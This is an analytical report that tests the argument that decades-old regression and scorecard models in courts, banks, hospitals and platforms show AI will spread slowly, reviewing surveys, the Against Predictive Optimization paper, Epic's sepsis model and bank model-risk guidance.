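# Old narrow models in production as evidence that AI spreads slowly

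## The argument and the terms it uses

Courts, insurers and child-protection agencies use predictive models to help make decisions about people, and many of these models are simple statistical formulas of a kind that has existed for decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer science researchers at Princeton University, treat the continued use of these formulas as evidence about AI in general. They argue that institutions adopt new methods slowly, so AI will change society over decades and people will have time to adjust. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

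The gap between what AI can do and what institutions use is now very wide. When a judge receives a criminal risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend again, the score usually comes from a regression, a formula that adds up a few facts about the defendant. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

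Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI" for both the judge's regression and Claude, and they move from one to the other in their argument, so it helps to have separate names for them.

### Kinds of model

A *narrow model* is built and trained for one prediction or decision task, such as scoring loan applicants. It becomes a *legacy narrow model* when an organisation keeps using it after more capable methods become available. A *production system* is software that an organisation relies on in its daily work, rather than software it is trying out. A *general-purpose model* can take on many tasks without being rebuilt for each. The main examples are large language models, which write text and computer code in response to ordinary instructions. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them.

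Narayanan and Kapoor picture the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, programmers no longer had to write out the rules for every task, though they still had to collect examples for the computer to learn from. Large language models have removed much of that work too, at least in some fields. For example, building a translation program was once a research project and is now fairly trivial.

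Four techniques matter for the argument. A regression multiplies each of a handful of facts by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual version is logistic regression, which turns the sum *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The *x*'s are the facts, which practitioners call features. The *b*'s are the weights, which a computer chooses so that the probabilities fit past cases as closely as possible. In an invented example, *z* starts at −2 and rises by 0.4 for each previous arrest and by 0.8 if the person is under 25. For a 22-year-old with two previous arrests, *z* is −0.4 and the estimated probability of another arrest is about 40%. A third previous arrest would bring *z* to 0 and the probability to 50%. A defence lawyer could redo the sum with a calculator and see what each fact contributed.

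A points-based scorecard simplifies the arithmetic further. Its designers usually start from a regression, scale the weights and round them to whole numbers, so that a clerk can add up the points and look up the risk in a table. In the invented example, each previous arrest would count for one point and being under 25 for two. Four points would mean a risk of 40%, and five points 50%.

The random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, gives up that transparency in return for flexibility. It consists of many decision trees, often hundreds, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions (is this person under 25? are there more than two previous arrests?) that ends in a prediction. The training program builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and bases each question on one of a few randomly selected features, so that the trees make different mistakes.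 The forest then averages their predictions or takes a vote. It can pick up patterns that no analyst specified, for instance that a previous arrest matters more for a young person than for an old one, but it has no short list of weights to read.

Transformers are a kind of neural network, a program with many layers of simple calculations whose weights, the numbers used in those calculations, are adjusted during training. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017. To handle text, a transformer cuts it into small pieces and represents each piece as a long list of numbers. At every layer it updates each list with information from other pieces, drawing most on the relevant ones, a step called attention. Most large language models are very big transformers, with billions of weights or more, and they acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text.

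The technique used to build a model does not determine how general it is. A transformer trained only to flag fraudulent card payments is a narrow model, even though the technique is modern.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that are often lumped together as "AI progress". They define *invention* as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* as the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption grows. A disruptive technology may not diffuse far until firms reorganise and societies change their norms and laws. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) credits this scheme to the classic theory of how innovations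 diffuse and to recent writers such as Jeffrey Ding, who studies how well different countries spread new technology through their economies.

They claim that each stage has its own speed limit. Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did during the decades when the field neglected neural networks, or when computer chips are not good enough. This limit matters least to them because they intend their argument to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

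The gap between a system that can do a task and one that does it reliably slows innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to beat any human at chess. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and gather better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades because a car learning on public roads can kill someone, so each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last. Much of what a business knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

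Adoption takes time even when a product is free and instantly available, because people have to change their working habits and learn where the product goes wrong. Diffusion is even slower, and Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent for it is electricity. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they note that dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners who brought in electric power without changing much else gained little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that individual habits change predictably, but rigid institutions may or may not reform. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although everyone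 can see the harm the delay does.

These stages feed back into one another. Developers learn what to fix from how people use a product, and the improved product attracts new users. A slow stage therefore delays the others. With electricity, computers and the internet, the whole loop took several decades.

The old predictive models are a visible example of the delay. A review of about 50 uses of predictive models found that most relied on regression or similar techniques. From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI diffusion in such domains "lags decades behind innovation". The wording is a little loose by their own definitions, under which a transformer is an invention and a risk score that used one would be an innovation. The delay they describe therefore seems to run from the invention of a method to its general use, with the building of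 products somewhere in between.

### The argument in five premises

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as the statement of a worldview and do not set out a numbered argument. The steps below are a reconstruction of how their case leads from old risk scores to the conclusion that society has time to deal with AI.

1. Organisations still use old narrow models for consequential decisions.
2. The old models persist because institutions take up new methods slowly.
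3. General-purpose AI will meet the same limits.
4. Slow uptake leaves society time to adapt.
5. That time covers the gravest risks from AI.

Most of this is close to what the two researchers wrote. They report finding that old models remain in use, and they explain this largely by safety. They say that the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave in use, and that regulators often enforce the resulting caution. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever the stakes are high, and they extend the argument to general-purpose AI by citing the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. They begin their discussion of speed by asking whether AI will progress gradually enough for people and institutions to adjust. Later they accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late to intervene, but add that they had not seen adoption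 that rapid in consequential tasks.

They defend the claim about the gravest risks less directly. The closest they come is a general principle in the 2025 guide that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many points at which to intervene. But in the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap. The economic argument rests on barriers to diffusion, while the safety argument rests mainly on the claim that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system behave as its developers and users intend. Someone could consistently accept the economic argument and reject the safety argument.

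The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but disagrees about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their case about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), their reply to Thompson, does not appeal to slow diffusion on this point. Their original analysis leaves out military AI because they thought its classified capabilities and distinctive dynamics needed separate treatment.

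Together, the five premises amount to a stronger claim for slow diffusion than its best-known defenders make. The argument is still worth testing in this form, because anyone who cites old risk scores as a reason for calm about AI's worst dangers needs all five to be true.

### Who holds which view

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a transformative but ordinary general-purpose technology, and that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and institutions change. This report calls their position the *normal-technology view*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its capabilities to keep growing, but they deny that this growth will remove the obstacles to using them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, after a year and a half of rapid technical progress. They still hold that people and organisations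 limit the pace of social change more than capabilities do, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study the bottlenecks.

The opposing *superintelligence view* holds that AI will automate AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. The mechanism is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The view's best-known statement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*. Many discussions now pair the two works. According to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the columnist Ezra Klein used them to represent rival visions of the coming years.

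The two camps are closer on the near term than that pairing suggests. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland in writing Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All of them agreed that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until *strong AGI* arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at a computer, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. They disagree about how such a system could come about. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long period of learning from use in the real world, which would be subject to the speed limits.

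The main reply to the five-premise argument is that the gravest risks could come from a few laboratories or a few attackers, without wide adoption in the rest of the economy. In that case, slow adoption by courts, hospitals and insurers would give society little protection. Scott Alexander makes the point about laboratories in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He also objects that the boldest users of a technology, not the most cautious, set the speed at which it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the point about attackers, agreeing that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything.

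## Which older models are still in use

The claim that institutions still run on old, simple models comes largely from one paper, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan co-wrote. The paper examines whether institutions can legitimately make decisions about people by predicting what those people will do, and was not intended to date the institutions' technology. It coined the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes, leading to decisions about individuals. The term covers software that estimates a defendant's chance of re-arrest. It excludes software that applies hand-written welfare rules, which doesn't learn from past cases, and software that picks neighbourhoods for police patrols, which makes decisions about places.

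In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that regression is the predominant method, that the models use fairly small sets of hand-picked features, that random forests are rare and that transformers are "nowhere to be found". In effect, they were claiming that the models are narrow and simple and that the methods are old. There is good evidence that most of the models are narrow and that the methods are old in several sectors, but the evidence that the models are simple is much patchier.

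### What the review recorded

To find examples, Wang and colleagues read the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, the first page of results on the technology news site Rest of World, and relevant papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, they read the descriptions of every contest with a prize above $50,000 and of the 70 most popular datasets. They then checked their list against three reports from industry and non-profit groups.

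This gave them 387 sources and 47 applications. The journal version that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 gives the same number of sources, and the 2025 essay's figure of "about 50" applications seems to be 47 rounded up.

The descriptions of those 47 applications differ more than the counts do. The 2023 draft calls them "potential" applications, and on the project's website Wang and colleagues introduce them as ones they "could conceive of as predictive optimization". *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the newsletter post that announced the paper, calls them "real-world applications".

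The inclusion criteria in the draft's appendix explain the more cautious wording. An application qualified if someone was using it, if Kaggle had a contest or dataset for the task, or if an academic paper mentioned the task as a possible use, so some of the 47 may never have been production systems. Wang and colleagues also included recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, though they acknowledge that these do not fit the definition precisely.

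The appendix describes how two of the researchers coded each source, but the procedure does not include recording the type of model, the number of features or the year the model was built. Readers therefore cannot check Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that "most" of these applications use regression against the published method. The pair know the field well and may be right, but the paper they draw on was an argument about legitimacy and is weak evidence of which techniques are common.

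The eight case studies are more reliable. Wang and colleagues chose them for the seriousness of the decision and the reach of the system, and included only systems that were still in use and reasonably well documented.

| System | Decision it informs | Reported details of the model |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether to release a defendant before trial, or what bail to set | Access to 137 features; model not public |
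| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment | Random forest planned for one component |
| HireVue | Whom to hire or interview | Needs data on 400 people in the job; method not given |
| Navigate | Which college students to offer help | Separate model for each college; method not given |
| Upstart | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Over 1,600 data points; method not disclosed |
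| Facebook suicide prevention | Whether to refer a user for a welfare check | Random forest |
| ImpactPro | Which patients enter a high-risk care programme | Predicts healthcare costs; method not given |
| Velogica | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what rate | Uses a questionnaire, criminal history and medical tests; method not given |

All eight case studies involve narrow models, but the appendix names the technique for only two of them. Both are random forests, a method that the 2025 essay describes as rare. The paper's clearest example of regression comes from outside the case studies. The credit-scoring company FICO compared regression with more complex methods and kept regression.

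### Three awkward cases

COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sells to American courts, had access to 137 features about each defendant. That is not a small set, though each score may use only some of them. Many of the features come from a questionnaire that asks defendants, for instance, whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal. COMPAS does count as an old model, since at least some of the data that Northpointe used to calibrate it dates from 2004 and 2005, according to its documentation.

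Upstart, an online lending platform, is a weaker example of an older model still in use. It claims to use more than 1,600 data points about each customer, including which college they attended, and to fully automate 73% of its loans. It promotes itself as a departure from the traditional credit score. The case study does not show that its model is a regression, and the company does not say what kind of model it uses.

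However, a model with many inputs can still be a regression. Wang and colleagues also discuss a proposal to use 3,305 inputs to predict which patients would die soon after a hip or knee replacement. They point out that no patient could make sense of so many inputs even if the model were a logistic regression. COMPAS and Upstart are therefore evidence against the "small set of features" in the 2025 essay, but they don't show whether the models are regressions.

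Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny tool to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In 2017 its creators announced that, when they rebuilt the tool after six months, they would add a flag for cases that staff must investigate, generated by a random forest. They gave the random forest's accuracy as 88%. This was only a plan, and it covered one component. The developers also later found that data leakage had inflated their original accuracy estimates. Leakage happens when the data used to build or test a model includes information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. Still, the county welfare department was preparing to use a more complex method within a year of launch, which suggests that it was not limited to regression.

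### Courts and public agencies

Courts supply the best evidence for the original claim. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, is a scorecard that adds up points for nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. The weights are public. Its developers drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. The Ohio Risk Assessment System started from a small sample of defendants in Ohio, and courts now use it across the country.

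More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools, according to a 2019 figure cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The figure measures how many people live in those places, not how many decisions involve the tools or how much weight judges give the scores.

Liu and colleagues found prediction systems at work in many other public services. Wisconsin uses one to identify pupils who may drop out, and Austria developed one to sort jobseekers by their prospects of finding work. Many local authorities lack the data or staff to build a model, so they use a public one or buy one from a vendor. Liu and colleagues deliberately make their argument independent of technique, defining automated decision systems to include anything from a regression on a few numbers to a large language model. Their examples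 therefore show how common prediction has become in public life, but not how old the models are.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the 11 agencies it reviewed had listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses involving generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6% of the total to 25%. That rise accounted for nearly half of the net increase in all uses.

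Three-quarters of the 2024 entries were not generative AI, but they were not necessarily legacy narrow models either. Some entries may describe projects still in development, and a non-generative model, such as an image classifier, can be recent. The inventories show agencies quickly adding new technology alongside existing systems, but they do not show agencies retiring old systems to make room for it.

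The pattern looks similar among financial regulators. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 53% were at least piloting classical machine learning, 52% generative AI, and 28% *agentic AI* (systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps with some independence). About a quarter used no large general-purpose model.

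### Banks and insurers

Finance has the most detailed record of which techniques organisations use, and it only partly fits the 2025 essay. The record comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The 118 firms that replied reported their AI uses by type of model.

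Gradient boosting was the most common technique, with 32% of all uses. Like a random forest, a gradient boosting model combines many decision trees, but its trees are built one after another, each trained to correct the earlier trees' errors. Transformers came next with 10%, followed closely by random forests and single decision trees. Those two tree methods were part of a long tail that also included linear models, the family to which regression belongs.

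British financial firms in 2024 relied largely on tree-based methods that date from around the turn of the century. This suggests that old techniques persist, but not that complex methods are rare, since boosted models and random forests are both hard to interpret.

The survey probably undercounts regression, though. The Bank and the FCA asked about AI, which they defined as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. A bank that has scored loan applicants with the same logistic regression since the 1990s may regard it as ordinary statistics and leave it out. The survey also counts uses, so a scorecard used to decide a million applications a year counts the same as a tool three people use to summarise contracts.

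*Foundation models*, the Bank's term for large general-purpose models, made up 17% of AI uses. Transformers made up 10%, even though most foundation models are transformers. Firms answered separate questions about the two, and some may have listed a language model they bought as "third-party or proprietary" when giving its type. Foundation models were most common in legal departments (29% of AI uses) and human resources (28%). Both departments handle a lot of documents, and banks usually make lending decisions elsewhere.

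Firms also rated each use by *materiality*, meaning its importance to the business, judged for example by the number of customers or amount of money involved.

| Materiality | All AI uses | Foundation model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62% | 71% |
| Medium | 22% | 17% |
| High | 16% | 12% |

Foundation model uses were skewed slightly towards less important work. The percentages imply that foundation models already accounted for about one in eight of the uses that firms considered highly material. Of those highly material foundation model uses, 18% were in retail banking.

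These figures are now two years old. The results of a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. Participation was voluntary, and *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), written for the law firm Burges Salmon, gave the deadline as 31 July 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that adoption reached 86%, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

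The new survey also covers AI agents. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a *Financial Times* report that 80% of the firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. With samples this small and self-selected, a difference of a few points between surveys means little, but a rise from 58% to 86% in four years is too large to dismiss.

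A worldwide survey of 352 financial firms by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 75% were at least piloting classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agentic AI. Among traditional institutions, as opposed to technology start-ups, generative AI was slightly ahead, by 75% to 73%. If these firms were keeping old models because they could not adopt new ones, classical machine learning should have had a much larger lead over generative AI.

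The survey is limited evidence about legacy models for two reasons. First, its "classical machine learning" category ranges from logistic regression to deep neural networks, so a firm in that category might be using a method from the 1950s or one from the 2010s. Second, the answers are hard to reconcile. Three-quarters of firms said they were adopting classical machine learning, but only 147 of the 352 reported using supervised learning, which trains models on labelled past cases and includes nearly all credit scores. Some respondents evidently did not know, or did not agree on, what the terms covered.

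The researchers also compared how many firms used each technique with how far those firms had got with AI overall. Generative AI had the most users, but a relatively small share of them had moved beyond pilots in their general use of AI. Few firms used methods such as graph models, which analyse networks of connections, but most of those that did were advanced users of AI. The Centre calls this a two-track sector, with wide and often shallow experimentation alongside deeper use of older and more specialised techniques.

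The most developed uses of AI were software development, where 42% of firms had fully deployed it, and fraud detection. About 54% of firms had reached at least the pilot stage with AI for credit risk and underwriting.

The sample probably overstates the use of newer methods. Firms volunteered, smaller ones were over-represented, and AI enthusiasts had more reason to reply. The survey also covers a single point in time, a limitation that a contributor from the International Monetary Fund singled out as a key weakness. A bank that tests a language model in its call centre and uses an old regression to approve mortgages would be counted once under each method. The survey can show that both are present, but not whether one is replacing the other.

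### Hospitals and medical devices

Medicine separates two properties that the 2025 essay tends to join. Its AI is overwhelmingly narrow, but much of it is not old.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In October 2023 the list had 692 entries, about three-quarters of them for radiology, and the agency stated that none used generative AI or a large language model. A typical device does one job, such as flagging a possible bleed on a brain scan, and the FDA authorises it for that use alone. Many of these devices analyse images with neural networks, which became good enough for the task only in the 2010s, so the models are specialised but their methods are fairly modern.

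The FDA's statement is three years old, and the agency has authorised hundreds more devices since, so the statement doesn't show whether any device on sale today contains a language model. The FDA's list gives each device's maker, medical field and date of authorisation, but not its type of model. In 2025 the FDA said it would look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

A device can also be authorised and on the list without any hospital using it. Hospitals do a good deal of their prediction with software that is not on the list, such as the sepsis alerts built into patient-record systems, or ImpactPro, which health systems use to pick patients for extra care. Evidence about these systems comes from individual investigators, who usually report how well a model works and for whom, but not what kind of model it is.

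### Online platforms

Large online platforms are the clearest exception to the idea that organizations keep using old predictive systems. Their ranking and advertising models make predictions about individuals billions of times a day, and engineers have rebuilt some of these models using the same ideas as large language models.

Engineers at Meta described one such rebuilding in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues, 2024). Earlier recommendation models were already neural networks, but they depended on very many features that engineers designed and maintained. Zhai and colleagues instead treated a person's history on the platform as a sequence, much as a language model treats a text, and trained a modified transformer to predict the next action. Their largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters. In live tests against the old system, it improved the company's measures by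 12.4%. Meta put it into production on several parts of a platform with billions of users.

The result is still a narrow model, since it only predicts what people will do with the next item. But it is neither old nor simple, and recommender systems are among the 47 applications on the 2023 list. The phrase "nowhere to be found" was therefore too strong for the whole list, even if it holds for courts and child welfare.

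The age of models can vary just as much within one company. In 2018, Facebook (owned by Meta) described its suicide-prevention model as a random forest. An organisation may rebuild the model that earns its revenue and leave others alone, so a single label for the age of models across a sector, or even within one firm, can mislead.

### Where the record is thin

Hardly anyone asks organisations how old their models are. The 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA is unusual in reporting how common particular techniques are, but it does not show when firms built their models. A system's name is a poor guide to its model's age, because developers can replace the model behind it. Upstart updated its model in July 2022, and the Allegheny tool's developers planned their first rebuild six months after launch.

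Organisations may not know which older models they still use. In 2024, 46% of the British firms that used or planned to use AI said they only partly understood the technology, largely because they had bought it from someone else. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that by 2026 outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems thoroughly, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

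The errors probably do not cancel out. Surveys about AI attract firms that are keen on it and miss regressions that nobody thinks of as AI, so they probably understate how much old statistics remains in use. Wang and colleagues started from news stories and contests, which favours controversial or technically interesting systems over a scorecard that has run for 30 years without attracting attention. The first premise is therefore probably true, and old models may be even more common than the surveys suggest. But the evidence does not support the claim that regression on a few features is the norm everywhere.

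| Sector | Dominant method | Date of evidence | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal courts | Scorecards and other statistical risk scores | 2019 to 2025 | No documented move to newer methods |
| US federal agencies | Mixed; 75% of listed uses not generative | 2023 and 2024 | Generative AI up from 6% to 25% of uses |
| Financial regulators worldwide | Classical machine learning and generative AI about level | October 2025 to January 2026 | Unknown; single snapshot |
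| UK finance | Gradient boosting, 32% of AI uses | 2024; agents, 2026 | 80% of firms have deployed agents, nearly all with limited autonomy |
| Finance worldwide | Classical machine learning (75% of firms) and generative AI (71%) | October 2025 to January 2026 | Newer methods in use beside older ones; replacement not measured |
| US medical devices | Narrow models, mostly for medical images | October 2023 | Many more devices; use of language models not tracked |
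| Large online platforms | Large neural networks | 2024 | Towards transformer-style models |

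## Why organisations keep an old model

Narayanan and Kapoor say organisations keep old models mainly for safety, but there may be other reasons. Replacing a model may be too expensive, the available alternatives may not predict any better, or nobody may have a reason to look for a better one. Only some of these reasons would also slow the spread of general-purpose AI.

### When replacing a model pays

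Suppose a new model would bring an organisation yearly gains of *G*, through fewer bad loans or fewer false alarms, and would cost *R* more each year to run. The organisation also has to pay a one-off *switching cost*, *S*, which covers everything it spends on replacing a working system, including integration, testing, approval and retraining. If the new model will last *n* years, replacement pays when

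*G* > *R* + *S*/*n*

In an invented example, a lender considers a new credit model that would save it $1.0 million a year but cost $4 million to install and $0.3 million a year more to run. Spread over the five years the lender expects to keep the model, installation costs $0.8 million a year. The total cost is then $1.1 million a year, so the lender would lose $0.1 million a year by switching. It keeps the old model, even though everyone at the company knows the new one is better.

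Suppose that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, halve the installation cost. The yearly share of that cost falls to $0.4 million, and the lender gains $0.3 million a year by switching. Any installation cost below $3.5 million would make switching worthwhile, so a fairly small drop in price could lead the lender to switch after a long period of no apparent change.

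Under this rule, rapid progress in AI can also be a reason to wait. If the lender expects a still better model to make the new one obsolete after three years, the original $4 million works out at $1.33 million a year, and switching looks much worse.

Safety rules raise *S* and often *R*. Where no better model exists, *G* is close to zero. When an organisation keeps an old model through neglect, either nobody has done the calculation or the people who would pay for a new model would not benefit from it.

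### Epic's sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a safety limit is a tool for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that gave every hospital patient a new risk score every 20 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were soon using it. Epic's patient-record software serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

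Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company identified sepsis cases from billing codes and counted each case as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Using these definitions, it reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

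In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the tool on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, and the AUC fell to 0.63. The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Yet it raised alerts for 18% of patients, and staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the moment they recognised it.

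Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's performance depended on the doctors. They assessed the model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, counting fewer of its predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
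| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score meant to alert them. Without such signs of suspicion, the model did no better than chance.

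Hospitals did have the antibiotic orders in real use, but only once a doctor had already acted. Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the orders, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, as a feature from the future that would not be available in real use therefore doesn't fit well. They also blame "complex models with unconstrained feature sets", which fits poorly because the model was a penalised logistic regression, an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is one of the simple methods that Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious institutions to prefer.

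The tool is also a strange example of slow adoption, since hundreds of hospitals took it up within three years of its release. *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*, from the American Council on Science and Health, quotes the Michigan researchers, who attribute this to loose federal regulation and the ease of adding the tool to existing record systems.

Hospitals had some grounds for keeping Epic's sepsis model. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, announced that its doctors had found that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. Singh also accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when to say it had started.

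Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new version uses an international definition of sepsis that did not exist when Epic built the first. It relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. It also uses gradient boosting, which makes it more complex than the first version.

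Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old regression and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new boosted trees. The new version did better at every site and on every measure, but false alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients.

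This variation supports a narrower version of the safety argument. Whatever technique a model uses, a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results, so each one has to spend time on its own tests. But complexity did not cause the original failure. Epic changed several things at once, so the boosted trees may not have caused the improvement, but they plainly did not prevent it.

### Rules for lenders and device makers

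In April 2026 three American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance states that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and that effective testing is more rigorous for complex and important models. A bank that replaces a scorecard with boosted trees therefore has more validation work to do, which raises the cost of switching.

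The guidance is not binding, however. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also gives old models no special treatment. The agencies call it sound practice to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes and to consider rebuilding a model that no longer performs well. They also accept that, for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining the underlying theory.

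The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the three agencies. In its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), it withdrew guidance it had kept since 1997 on credit-scoring models.

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because the technology was new and changing quickly. In November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of those systems, including in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks may classify risk by what a failure could cause, how freely the system can act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

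According to Newsroom America, the framework is a resource for examiners and places no new expectations on banks. Still, if examiners follow it, banks will have less regulatory reason to prefer a technique just because it is simple.

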